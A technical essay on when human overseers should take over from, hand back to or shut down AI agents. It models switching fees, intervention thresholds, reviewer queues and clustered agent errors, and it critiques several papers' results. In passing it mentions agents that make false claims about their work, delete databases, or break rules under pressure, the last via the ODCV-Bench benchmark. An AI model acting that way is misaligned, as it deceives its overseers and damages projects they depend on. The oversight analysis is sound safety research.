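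If a takeover and a handback have different fees, the same calculation gives 4h³/(3σ²) for the sum of the two fees, and the levels remain at h and −h. Takeovers and handbacks alternate, so without discounting only that sum matters. A slow handback procedure should therefore make the overseer as reluctant to take over as a slow takeover procedure would.

De Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, found the same cube-root formula for a trader who switches between the largest allowed bets on a rising and a falling price. They also explain why a simpler rule fails. It compares the fee with the expected gain from switching permanently, and so ignores later switches. If x is Brownian, any positive x adds up to an unlimited expected gain over time. An overseer following this rule would therefore take over whenever x is above zero and hand back whenever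 it is below, and using zero as the single level for both causes endless switching.

The formula is different if x is pulled back towards zero at rate ε and its fluctuations are small compared with the fee. De Lataillade and colleagues find that the threshold then approaches εK, where the expected gain from a permanent switch just covers the fee. The simpler rule is right in this case because large gains are so rare that it makes sense to take any gain that covers the fee.

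At the other extreme, x may change so much between checks that its present value barely helps predict the next one. The threshold is then K per step. An overseer who can step in only between long, unrelated tasks should take over only if the benefit on the next task alone exceeds the fee. The cube-root formula is accurate only when steps are small compared with h. In the simulations of de Lataillade and colleagues, it was slightly off even when a typical step was 0.2% of the fee, because such a step is about a ninth of the threshold. With the five-minute fee and a check every minute, a typical step is about a quarter of h, so the formula is only a rough guide.

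AI overseers use bands too. *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast robot controller that estimates its own chance of success. When the estimate falls below one level, a slower agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes over, and it returns control when the estimate is 0.05 above that level. (The handback level is the higher one because the estimate measures confidence instead of risk.) On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the combined system succeeded 74.5% of the time, against 39.8% for the controller alone. The agent acted in 30% of the combined system's steps. This result is for the whole system, so it is not evidence for a gap of 0.05 in particular. The right gap depends on the penalty for a handoff and how much the estimate fluctuates, so there is no reason to expect 0.05 to suit another system.

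### When is it better to switch only one way?

In the Brownian example, x eventually reaches every level, so switching again always becomes worthwhile at some point. If the possible advantage has a limit, a high enough fee can rule out one or both kinds of switch. In Xia and Yao's model, the high mode has an extra running cost c, and the fees are K_h to enter it and K_ℓ to leave it. Comparing these fees with the high mode's permanent advantage gives five cases.

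| Permanent advantage of the high mode | Best rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goes below −K_ℓ and above K_h | Enter at one threshold, leave at a lower one | c = 0.5, K_ℓ = 2, K_h = 2 |
| Goes below −K_ℓ but never above K_h | Leave at a threshold, never enter | c = 0.5, K_ℓ = 2, K_h = 4.5 |
| Goes above K_h but never below −K_ℓ | Enter at a threshold, never leave | c = 0.5, K_ℓ = 6, K_h = 2 |
| Stays between −K_ℓ and K_h | Keep the starting mode forever | c = 0.5, K_ℓ = 6, K_h = 4.5 |
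| Is always below −K_ℓ | Use the low mode from the start | c = 1.2, K_ℓ = 2, any K_h |

With the other quantities at their earlier values, the permanent advantage ranges from −5 to about 4.1 when c = 0.5, and from −12 to about −2.9 when c = 1.2. The high mode's permanent advantage is negative in very bad states, so there are always states where it is not the best choice.

If the high mode is human control, the third row describes a team that can take over with one click but needs a long briefing to hand back. A human on this team who takes over should never hand the task back. The team could restore two-way switching by shortening the briefing.

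In the one-way cases, Xia and Yao also prove that the controller should wait beyond the break-even point. A permanent switch gains nothing when its advantage exactly equals the fee. Waiting leaves open the chance of a larger gain, and the controller avoids the fee if the advantage shrinks instead.

### When does a pair of thresholds fail?

The argument for two thresholds relied on D rising with x, which it doesn't in an example from Bayraktar and Egami. The two modes earn 1.8x^0.25 and 1.2x^0.75 per unit of time. Suppose the first is a human and the second an agent, both answering questions at a help desk, and x is the volume of questions. The human earns more than the agent when x is below 2.25 and less when x is above it.

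Bayraktar and Egami solve this problem for two sets of fees. In the first, the overseer receives 2 for a takeover and pays 3 for a handback. The overseer should take over when x falls to 1.97 and hand back when it rises to 3.90, which is an ordinary pair of thresholds. In the second, a takeover costs 5 and a handback costs 1. The overseer should hand back when x rises to 4.01, but take over only when x is between 0.014 and 0.710. Below 0.014, there are so few questions that it hardly matters who answers them, and a takeover would not earn back its fee.

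A simple test can detect this in advance. If the state moves the same way in both modes, a takeover can be worthwhile only where the human earns at least ρK more per unit of time than the agent (ρ is the discount rate). Elsewhere, briefly delaying the takeover saves more in interest on the fee than it loses in reward. In the help-desk example ρ is 0.1, so a fee of 5 requires an extra 0.5 per unit of time, which the human earns only when x is between about 0.008 and 1.2. When this condition holds in the middle of the range but fails at both ends, the takeover region can't extend to either end. Egami's result still applies, but the interval depends on the starting point. From x = 0.005 the overseer waits for x to rise to 0.014, and from x = 2 they wait for it to fall to 0.710.

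#### When one number is not enough

An agent may have the same 5% chance of running a wrong command in a scratch folder and in a live customer database. The overseer should accept that risk in the folder but probably not in the database. The chance of error at which the overseer should take over therefore depends on the damage an error would do. When the rule depends on both the chance of error and the damage, the boundary of the takeover region is a curve.

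*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a formula for a boundary of this kind. It concerns p, a human's propensity to override a robot, and finds the smallest p at which an override can be worth its cost:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{x^\top C_H\,x}{x^\top (C_H+C_A)\,x}$$

Here x is a list of numbers describing the state, and the matrices C_H and C_A determine the costs of switching to the human and to the robot. Suppose x has two components, C_H weights their squares by 1 and 4, and C_A weights them by 4 and 1. The threshold is 0.2 in the state (1, 0) and 0.8 in the state (0, 1), so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would be wrong in both.

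Some systems therefore monitor more than one quantity. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), for example, uses the novelty and risk of the situation to decide when a robot needs help.

In principle, the overseer could still use a single number, D itself, however many variables the state includes, taking over when D reaches K and handing back control when it falls to −K. But this doesn't save any effort, because computing D requires solving the whole problem. A risk score is a good substitute only if it ranks situations in nearly the same order as D.

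#### When the past matters

When the state includes a memory of recent errors, as in the model of Yan and colleagues, the takeover level for any other quantity depends on that memory. For example, if one test is failing, an overseer might leave control with an agent that has worked without trouble for an hour but take over from one that has just made three false claims about the code.

A deadline also moves the levels, since a late switch has less time to earn back its fee.

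#### When a takeover comes too late

Human control is most valuable when a project is in trouble but still repairable. If an agent has overwritten all but one of the files and nobody has a backup, a person who takes over incurs the switching cost and has little left to save. D therefore rises as the damage grows and then falls, so under the rule "take over once the damage exceeds a certain level", people would take over hopeless projects. If the agent could still damage something else, the overseer should shut it down, which stops the harm without using hours of someone's time.

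*An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon* (Zervos, Oliveira and Duckworth, 2016) adds a permanent exit to the model of a project that can be open or closed. The best strategy can then take eight forms. In some of them, when an open project is doing badly enough that temporary closure and abandonment are both plausible, the owner should wait before choosing. The owner abandons the project if the price falls further, but closes it temporarily if the price *rises* to a certain level, because the project is then worth keeping.

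The price in this model moves the same way in both modes, so the comparison with a human who repairs things is loose. Still, an overseer could face a similar choice when an agent is halfway through restoring a damaged database. If the restored tables turn out to be usable, that good news should prompt a person to take over and finish the job, and if they are corrupt, the overseer should shut the agent down and start again.

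## How much residual risk does each extra intervention remove?

A lower takeover threshold means less harm but more interventions. The tradeoff is easiest to work out for impulse control, where the overseer repairs the project in a single step instead of taking it over. In this example, the overseer minimises the average cost per hour.

Let x be a risk index that wanders randomly with volatility σ and can't go below zero (formally, Brownian motion reflected at zero). Harm accrues at qx² per hour, so doubling x quadruples the rate. The overseer intervenes whenever x reaches a threshold b, and each intervention costs K and resets x to zero.

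By Itô's formula, x² grows by σ² per hour on average. Between interventions it has to grow from 0 to b², which takes b²/σ² hours on average. Similarly, x⁴ grows at an average rate of 6σ²x² and has to reach b⁴, so the total of x² between two interventions averages b⁴/(6σ²). Multiplying this total by q and dividing by the average time gives the harm per hour. The frequency of interventions F and the residual harm R are therefore

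$$F=\frac{\sigma^2}{b^2},\qquad R=\frac{qb^2}{6},\qquad\text{so}\qquad FR=\frac{q\sigma^2}{6}.$$

In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) derived the same averages for a controller that pushes a wandering signal back to zero.

The threshold cancels out of the product FR, so halving the harm always takes twice as many interventions. If σ = 1 and q = 6, then FR = 1. One intervention per hour leaves 1 unit of harm per hour, two leave 0.5, three leave 0.33 and four leave 0.25. The second intervention therefore removes 0.5 units, while the fourth removes 0.08.

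This tradeoff depends on how harm grows with the index. If harm were proportional to x instead of x², R would be proportional to b, and halving the harm would take four times as many interventions.

No cleverer timing can improve on the threshold. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, prove that the formula for the total of x² holds for essentially any stopping time, with the average of x⁴ at that moment in place of b⁴. If Z is the value of the index when the overseer intervenes, then

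$$FR=\frac{q\sigma^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^4]}{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]^2}.$$

The last fraction is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if Z is the same every time, as it is under a threshold rule. For an overseer who intervenes on a fixed timetable, the fraction is 3. They would need three times as many interventions to keep harm at the same level. (A timetable does save the effort of watching the index, which this model treats as free.)

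### The best threshold

The total cost per hour is KF + R, or Kσ²/b² + qb²/6. It is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$b^*=\left(\frac{6K\sigma^2}{q}\right)^{1/4}.$$

With σ = 1, q = 6 and K = 1, the best threshold is 1. The overseer intervenes once an hour on average, and fees and harm each come to 1 per hour, for a total of 2. If the fee K rises to 16, the best threshold only doubles, to 2. The overseer then intervenes once every four hours on average, and fees and harm each rise to 4 per hour, for a total of 8.

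The hysteresis band in the earlier example widened with the cube root of the fee because the human's advantage there was proportional to x. Here harm grows with x², so the root is a fourth root instead. Basei finds the same fourth root for an energy retailer who discounts future profits. When the fee is small, the discount rate makes no difference to the threshold.

Economists use this formula for firms that pay a fixed "menu cost" to change a price. *Price Setting with Menu Cost for Multi-Product Firms* (Alvarez and Lippi, 2012) extends it to a firm that can reset several prices for one fee. An overseer might similarly repair four independent parts of a project in one intervention. The best rule is to add up the squares of the four indices and intervene when the sum reaches a fixed level, so either one very bad part or several moderately bad ones can trigger an intervention. With σ = 1,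 q = 6 and K = 1, this takes 2.83 interventions per hour at a total cost of 5.66, compared with 4 interventions per hour and a total cost of 8 if each part is repaired separately.

### What does a wrong threshold cost?

If the overseer uses a threshold r times the best one, fees are divided by r² and harm is multiplied by r². The two were equal at the optimum, so the total cost is multiplied by

$$\frac{r^2+r^{-2}}{2}.$$

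An overseer who overestimates K sets the threshold too high, with these results:

| Overestimate of K | Threshold | Residual harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19% too high | +41% | +6% |
| 4 times | 41% too high | +100% | +25% |
| 16 times | 100% too high | +300% | +113% |
| 100 times | 216% too high | +900% | +405% |

Underestimating q by the same factor has the same effect. Misjudging σ has a larger effect because the formula contains σ², so a twofold error raises the total cost by 25%.

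A twofold error in the fee therefore adds only 6% to the total, which is reassuring because few teams know what a handoff costs them to within a factor of two. But the harm still rises by 41%, and the total stays nearly level only because the overseer saves on fees. If the people harmed are not the people who pay for the interventions, those savings do not compensate them for the extra harm.

The fee should not be rounded down to zero, though. Basei shows that the value of the problem becomes extremely sensitive to the fee as the fee approaches zero. In the example here, raising the fee K from 1 to 1.01 adds 0.01 to the hourly cost, while raising it from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.2.

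The calculation also assumes that the overseer reads the index correctly. If the index always shows half the true risk, the overseer intervenes at twice the intended level, and harm quadruples. Errors that cancel out on average also raise the total cost. Suppose the overseer aims for b = 1 but misreads the index, so that half the interventions happen at a true value of 0.5 and half at 1.5. There are then 0.8 interventions and 2.05 units of harm per hour, so the total cost is 2.85 instead of 2.

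Jumps in x are a more serious problem, because the model assumes that x moves continuously and the overseer can always act at exactly b. A real agent can delete a database with one command while x is close to zero. If such accidents happen once every 100 hours and each costs 200, they add 2 per hour, as much as everything else in the example combined. Changing b would not reduce this cost, but backups or tighter permissions might.

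The model also assumes that every intervention restores the project completely. If the agent does irreversible damage, x never returns to zero, so the average over many identical fresh starts no longer applies.

These calculations are possible because the example is simple. Ludkovski (2022), in *Regression Monte Carlo for Impulse Control*, notes that impulse control problems rarely have explicit solutions and that most of the solved ones have a single state variable and rules that don't change over time. For a realistic project, the overseer would have to estimate the frontier between F and R by simulation.

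### A cap on interventions acts like a price

A team may have no idea what K is but know that it can spare someone only once every four hours. Under a cap of F interventions per hour, the threshold has to be σ/√F. An overseer with no cap would choose the same threshold if the fee were

$$K=\frac{q\sigma^2}{6F^2}.$$

The fee that has the same effect as a cap of F equals the rate at which harm falls as F increases. With σ = 1 and q = 6, a cap of one intervention every four hours is equivalent to a fee of 16. If the actual fee is 1, the remaining 15 is the *shadow price* of the cap, meaning the net benefit of one more intervention. A team that could hire extra help for less than 15 per intervention should do so. Doubling the cap divides the equivalent fee by four.

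Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable price reproduces a cap exactly in their problem, in which a sensor sends measurements of a wandering signal to a distant receiver. Their cap applies to the long-run average rate. A fixed allowance, such as three takeovers per session, is different, because the price of using one depends on how many remain and how much time is left. (Setting the price is harder still if the overseer has to learn q and σ while using up the allowance.)

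In their model, each measurement also occupies the channel for a random time. Even with no cap and no fee, the sensor should usually wait until the signal has moved some distance before sending again. A measurement sent too early would add little information and keep the channel busy when a large change came. Similarly, a human reviewer who is checking a minor action may be unavailable when a more serious one comes up.

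### A limit on catastrophe is a different objective

In the example with K = 1, harm averages 1 per hour. This could come from frequent small errors, or entirely from a disaster that causes 1,000 units of harm and has a 0.006x² chance of happening per hour. The expected harm is the same in both cases, so the best threshold is still 1. But in the second case, the chance of disaster averages 0.1% per hour, and the chance of at least one over 1,000 hours is about 63%.

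Suppose an organisation instead requires that this chance be at most 1%. The hourly chance has to fall a hundredfold, so the overseer has to intervene a hundred times as often, which means 100 times an hour with a threshold of 0.1. An overseer who minimised expected cost would do this only if the disaster cost 10 million instead of 1,000. Nobody can repair a project 100 times an hour, so the agent should not run without other safeguards.

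A hard limit on the chance of disaster also makes small errors in the threshold matter. Setting the threshold 10% too high raises the expected cost by only about 2%, but it raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 1.2%, which breaks the limit.

### When human reviewers form a queue

The analysis so far assumes that a reviewer is always free to intervene. When many agents share a few reviewers, lowering the escalation threshold sends the reviewers more cases and makes everybody wait longer. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard queueing formula to connect the escalation rule with staffing. The average wait is the probability that an arriving case has to wait, divided by the reviewers' spare capacity. Suppose five reviewers each handle 1.2 cases per minute, for a total capacity of 6 per minute. If cases arrive at random at 4.2 per minute, the average wait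 is about 13 seconds. At 5.9 per minute it is almost 10 minutes, and at 6 it grows without limit.

Using AI to save reviewers' time may not shorten the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a model in which AI assistance reduces the average human time per task but increases the average wait. It also notes that carefully reviewing one draft delays any other tasks that are waiting.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out the best escalation rule for such a queue. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score s between 0 and 1. The controller either leaves a case to the algorithm, at an expected cost of c(s, θ), or sends it to the reviewers for a fee c_h. The state θ describes how reliable the algorithm currently is. It changes at random, and in a worse state the same score means a higher expected cost. Waiting cases incur a further cost that grows with the backlog n.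 If V(n, θ) is the lowest expected discounted cost from then on, the controller should escalate a case when

$$c(s,\theta)\;\ge\;c_h+V(n+1,\theta)-V(n,\theta).$$

The difference V(n + 1, θ) − V(n, θ) is the shadow price of a place in the queue. It accounts for this case's wait and the delay it adds for others. Since c(s, θ) rises with s, the rule is a threshold on the risk score.

Wang and Rachev prove that this threshold never falls as the backlog grows. When the queue is long, the controller should leave more of the moderately risky cases to the algorithm. The proof relies on V being convex in n, which means that each additional case in the queue adds at least as much cost as the one before. One step in their argument is too quick, since the lower of two convex functions is not always convex. The conclusion still holds because the two options involve the same function, shifted by one place.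 If D(n) is the shadow price and c is the cost of leaving the case to the algorithm, then adding one case to the queue raises the cost of the better option by

$$\min\{c,\;c_h+D(n+1)\}+\max\{D(n)-c,\;-c_h\},$$

and neither term falls as n grows if D doesn't.

Their second monotonicity result is that the threshold falls, or at least doesn't rise, when the algorithm becomes less reliable. This needs an assumption because unreliability has two opposite effects. It increases the expected loss from errors, which favours escalation, but it also means reviewers can expect more cases, which raises the shadow price of their time. Wang and Rachev assume that the expected loss rises at least as much as the shadow price, for every score and every backlog. This is hard to check in advance because the shadow price comes from the solution. The assumption probably fails in their own simulation, where a case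 with a score of zero has no expected loss in either state, so the shadow price could never rise with unreliability. The threshold in the simulation falls anyway, so the assumption is stronger than necessary.

In that simulation, 10 cases arrive per minute and five reviewers can each handle 1.2 per minute. (Wang and Rachev give the total capacity as 7.5, but 5 × 1.2 is 6.) The algorithm becomes unreliable every 20 minutes on average, for 5 minutes at a time, and its errors cost twice as much during those periods.

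| Rule | Total cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Reacts to backlog only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Reacts to backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

At face value, almost all of the savings come from reacting to the backlog. Reacting to reliability as well saves only another 3.5% but nearly halves the rate of severe errors.

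However, the fixed threshold looks poorly chosen. Wang and Rachev blame its cost partly on long queues, yet an average queue of 0.22 means the reviewers were idle about 96% of the time. With the stated parameters, never escalating would cost about 64 per minute, so the figures in the table appear to be costs per minute. On that scale, standard queueing formulas give a cost of about 23 for a fixed threshold of 0.3, which is lower than the reported cost of the optimal rule. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for the size of the benefit, although the theorem about backlogs doesn't depend on it.

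The evidence for adjusting to the queue is stronger when the workload varies unpredictably. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study a platform that sends some posts to human moderators. Their rule uses the number of similar posts already waiting as an estimate of the shadow price, and sends a post for review only if the expected loss avoided, suitably weighted, exceeds that estimate. They bound the gap between the rule's average loss and a benchmark that accounts for limited human capacity. If posts stay visible 100 times longer, this upper bound grows only 10-fold, whereas the worst-case gap for relying entirely on AI or entirely on humans grows at least 100-fold. This holds even if arrivals and staffing vary over time.

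Raising the threshold when reviewers are busy helps minimise expected cost, but it can violate a hard safety limit. Wang and Rachev also consider such a limit, which sets a maximum threshold for each reliability state, and reviewers must see every case above it. If the average number of these mandatory cases exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the queue grows forever or the controller breaks the limit, whatever rule it uses.

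With the simulated score distribution, a maximum threshold of 0.25 would send reviewers 5.3 cases per minute, which is within their capacity of 6. If the maximum drops to 0.15 while the algorithm is unreliable, reviewers receive 7.8 cases per minute, and a typical five-minute episode adds about nine cases to the backlog. Clearing it takes about 13 minutes, so reviewers would usually finish before the next episode, but not if two came close together.

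## What changes when an agent's errors come in clusters?

In Wang and Rachev's queue, the algorithm becomes unreliable at random times that don't depend on its earlier mistakes. When an agent works on one long task, its mistakes may themselves make it unreliable. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it again. In that case, an overseer would have a reason to take over even after an error that did little damage, because more errors are likely to follow.

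Yan and colleagues build their switching model around this possibility. They represent errors as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event raises the rate of later events for a while. With one type of error, the rate at time t is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\varphi(t-t_i).$$

Here μ is the rate of spontaneous errors, meaning those not triggered by an earlier error, the tᵢ are the times of past errors, and φ(u) is how much an error raises the error rate a time u later. If n is the area under φ, each error directly triggers n more on average. Those trigger n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, each spontaneous error therefore starts a cluster of 1/(1 − n) errors on average. The average cluster has two errors when n = 0.5 and four when n = 0.75.

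The full model has two types of error. An *action error* is an invalid action, such as the failed read in the Azure session, and a *state error* is a false claim about the project, such as the one about npm. An error of either type can raise the rate of both. In the simulations, n is 0.5, a run lasts 8 time units, and half of the errors that an error triggers come within 1.5 time units.

### Recent errors as part of the state

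The rate λ depends on the time of every past error, which would make the state grow without limit. There is a shortcut if φ decays exponentially, so that φ(u) = αe^(−βu). The overseer then needs only one number,

$$Z(t)=\sum_{t_i<t}e^{-\beta(t-t_i)},\qquad \lambda(t)=\mu+\alpha Z(t).$$

This *exponential filter* rises by 1 at each error and decays at rate β between errors. If the half-life is ten minutes, an agent that made errors 10 and 20 minutes ago has Z = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that made a single error about four minutes ago has about the same Z. All else being equal, the overseer should treat the two agents alike.

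When φ has another shape, a sum of exponentials can approximate it. Yan and colleagues use 20 decay rates for each type of error, which adds 40 variables to the state. The switching equation and the verification argument still apply, but the equation has too many variables to solve on a grid.

*Markov approximation for controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions with general kernels* (2025) gives the basic method for approximating φ. Bielecki, Mastrolia and Yan (2026), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions*, extend it to cases where the controller's actions change φ, and also let the error rate affect the project's volatility. They prove that as the approximation of φ improves, the best achievable value converges to the true one. The proof runs the exact and approximate models on the same random events and bounds the difference between them. If ε is the area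 between the true φ and its approximation, their inequalities imply that the error in the value is at most a constant times ε^(1/3). Reducing ε by a factor of eight therefore only halves the bound, and because the constant is unknown, the bound can't be calculated for any particular system.

### Do errors cluster in real logs?

Yan and colleagues tested whether recent errors help predict later ones. Their first set of records comes from the 635,886 sessions that Richards, Horikawa and colleagues collected from GitHub for *AgentLogs* (2026), nearly all by GitHub's Copilot agent. Yan and colleagues used 163 of these sessions, from five repositories, with 50 action errors and 111 state errors. They fitted their models to 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors.

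The second set comes from ODCV-Bench, which Li, Fung and colleagues built to test whether agents break rules under pressure to meet a target (*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). Yan and colleagues instead used the transcripts to count technical failures, such as malformed commands and calls to tools that don't exist. They found such failures in 270 of the 9,017 decisions across 950 runs.

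In both cases, the comparison is between a model that uses the error history and one that has the same background information but no history. Each model's score is its log-likelihood in nats (natural-log units), which is higher when the model predicts a high error rate at times when errors occur and a low rate at other times.

| Records | What the model predicts | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
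|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | When errors occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs | When errors occur, and their type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The timing gain on AgentLogs is about 21% more likelihood per error, and the gain on ODCV-Bench is about 15% per failure. These are modest improvements, and Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory. They describe the AgentLogs labels as provisional, and they dropped any session in which they couldn't settle every label, which left 86 of 209 sessions in the last round of labelling. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error. An earlier split with 26 test sessions gave a 95% interval for the timing gain of −2.1 to 6.5, and they had already explored the data when they moved to the larger test set. The history also made predictions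 slightly worse in one of the five repositories.

Another problem is that the clock keeps running while the agent is idle. The 163 sessions total 1.44 million minutes, an average of about six days each, while the filters in this fit cover timescales of 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. An agent can make errors only while it is working, so on this clock its errors would fall close together even if they were unrelated. The comparison model accounts for the age of the session but not for whether the agent is active. ODCV-Bench avoids this problem because its clock counts decisions.

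### Does one error cause the next?

Errors can also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all sessions have a constant rate of one error per hour and the other half have five. The average rate is 3 per hour, but right after an error it is 4.33, even though no error causes another, because the error probably came from a session with the higher rate. In ODCV-Bench, the comparison model accounts for some of this clustering by including the scenario and the AI model, but errors would still cluster in a session with a missing program because every attempt to use it would fail.

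Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, analyses a similar ambiguity in data on how success falls with task length. Such data cannot show whether the risk of failure changes during a task or only differs between tasks, but repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two. Zhao applied this to records from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In the older of two releases, all five leading models showed evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, which would fit either compounding errors or long tasks being disproportionately hard. In the newer release, this evidence disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

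An experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that earlier errors lead to later ones. Language models kept a running sum of numbers they looked up in a dictionary, and the researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Coding agents now usually reason before they act, so the effect may be weaker in them, although adding numbers is very different from repairing a build.

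The cause of the clustering matters most when the overseer is deciding when to return control to the agent. If each error makes further errors more likely for a while, the overseer can return control after a period without errors. But if the errors clustered because the task was hard, an error-free period under human control is weak evidence of how the agent will do when it gets the task back.

### Switching by rate

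In Yan and colleagues' control model, the human in mode H chooses how hard to work on the project and how much effort e, between 0 and 1, to spend on checking. In mode A, a fixed AI policy does the work, with e = 0.01. An action error biases the agent's later recommendations, and this bias has a half-life of about a third of a time unit. A high error rate also makes quality more volatile. The objective adds up the value of the project and subtracts operating costs, switching fees and a penalty for volatility.

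The overseer sets the rate ν at which a switch occurs, and the switch then happens at a random time, after an average wait of 1/ν. Denkert, Pham and Warin (2024) developed this approach for learning algorithms in *Control randomisation approach for policy gradient and application to reinforcement learning*. The expected result changes smoothly with the rate, so an algorithm can work out whether raising or lowering the rate would improve it.

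High rates carry a running cost of κν²/2 until the switch happens. If D is the advantage of the other mode over the present one, the best rate maximises ν(D − K) − κν²/2, which gives

$$\nu^*=\frac{D-K}{\kappa},$$

or zero if D is below K. There is still a band in which control stays where it is, but outside it the overseer becomes gradually more insistent instead of switching at once. In the simulations K = 0.2, κ = 0.3 and the maximum rate is 4. An advantage of 0.5 leads to a rate of 1, and the rate reaches its maximum at an advantage of 1.4.

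With exact switching, D can never exceed the fee K. Here, under the near-optimal benchmark, starting with the agent is worth 0.97 more than starting with the human, almost five times the fee. At a constant rate ν, the running cost adds an average of 0.15ν to each switch, so a takeover at full urgency adds an average of 0.6 to the fee of 0.2. This may partly explain why halving the fee did not increase switching in the experiments.

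It is also an odd feature for a safety system, since the most urgent takeovers carry the largest penalty. If the eight time units represent an eight-hour day, a takeover at the maximum rate still takes 15 minutes on average, and about one in seven takes more than half an hour. Raising the rate therefore can't replace a separate stop button.

### What the learned policy achieves

Yan and colleagues trained the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The program simulates many runs, estimates whether each choice turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better choices more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Training used 15.7 million decisions, equivalent to about 98,000 full runs. The policy takes as input the time, the project's quality, who has control, the error counts and the 40 filters. It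 receives the agent's recommendation only in mode A.

They then evaluated every policy on 4,096 new runs from each starting mode. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Agent starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information benchmark | −93.262 | −94.230 |
| Learned policy with filters | −93.608 | −94.676 |
| Learned policy without filters | −94.954 | −97.219 |
| Agent always in control | −98.127 | |
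| Human always in control | | −96.027 |

When the agent starts, the learned policy gains 4.5 points over leaving the agent alone, which is 93% of the distance to the benchmark. When the human starts, it gains 1.35 points over keeping the human, or 75% of the distance. (The benchmark is itself a neural network's approximation, so the true optimum may be higher.)

However, an agent that nobody ever overrides is a weak baseline. An overseer who takes over once and never hands control back should score roughly −96.5, which is the permanent human's score minus the penalty for one switch. An overseer limited to one takeover could therefore gain about a third of the 4.5 points.

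The benchmark knows the true error rates and the bias in the agent's recommendations, which the learned policy has to do without. A second theorem bounds the loss from not seeing the bias by

$$2L\int_0^T\sqrt{B(t)}\,dt,$$

where B(t) is the mean squared error of the overseer's estimate of the bias, and L measures how much the bias matters to the decision. The factor of 2 arises because a wrong estimate can distort both the value of the best action and the value of the action chosen. The theorem assumes that the switching equation has a smooth solution. Neither theorem limits the loss from imperfect training.

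That loss can be large. The filters helped PPO but lowered the scores of two other standard learning methods. The method that came closest to the benchmark in the study by Bielecki and colleagues did worst here and scored below the agent that nobody overrides. As in the fee experiments, the intervals of about ±0.25 exclude variation between training runs, so the comparison between learners is less certain than reporting scores to three decimal places makes it look.

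### Riskier agents and dearer humans

When Yan and colleagues varied how strongly errors trigger other errors, the learned policy's use of the human changed greatly. The third column below is calculated from their parameters with the standard formula for the average of a Hawkes process. The other columns show their results for runs that begin with the agent in control.

| Strength of triggering | Human's share of the time | Errors if nobody intervenes | Errors under the learned policy |
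|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times baseline | 0.9% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 times baseline | 73.6% | 8.6 | 5.1 |

Under oversight, the agent most prone to clusters of errors makes the fewest errors, because its human overseer spends the most time in control. Ranking the three agents by these error counts would put them in the wrong order.

The first row also shows why the model should be applied to real agents with caution. At half the baseline strength, each error triggers 0.25 more on average, and the policy hardly uses the human. In the fit to the full ODCV-Bench records, a failure adds only about 0.17 to the expected number of later failures, assuming one tool call per decision. Yan and colleagues caution against reading these coefficients as the number of failures that one failure causes. The fitting method also shrinks them towards zero, and the failures in the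 records are malformed commands, which differ from the errors in the simulation. Still, the case for frequent takeovers depends on the baseline assumption that each error triggers 0.5 more, which nothing in the logs supports.

Raising the fixed cost of human control has the opposite effect to stronger triggering. When this cost rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the human's share of the time in runs that began under the human fell from 99.6% to 19.1%, an even steeper fall than in runs that began under the agent. Errors rose from 4.9 to 6.1 per run, and the share of runs with at least three errors within one time unit rose from 34% to 57%. The human checked harder while in control, but not enough to make up for having less time in control.

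These results also depend heavily on the volatility penalty. With the published parameters, the penalty is about 64 points per run even if no error triggers another. At the average quality the learned policy reaches, the finished project is worth only about 2.6 points, while fixed costs are 14 points higher for a full run under human control than for one under the agent. Takeovers are worthwhile in this simulation mainly because they make quality less erratic. An overseer who cared only about average quality and cost would probably leave the agent in control almost all the time.

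### What checking is assumed to do

The logs record no experiment in which someone checked an agent's work and then counted its later errors. That benefit enters the model as an assumption:

$$\lambda=\mu+(1-e)\times(\text{effect of past errors}).$$

With e = 0.9, checking removes 90% of the errors that past errors would have triggered and none of the spontaneous ones. To support this, Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which outside feedback helped language models repair code. Those experiments make some benefit plausible but give no evidence of its size. The logs also don't support the assumption that the overseer learns of errors promptly, because the labels could be based on evidence from later in the session.

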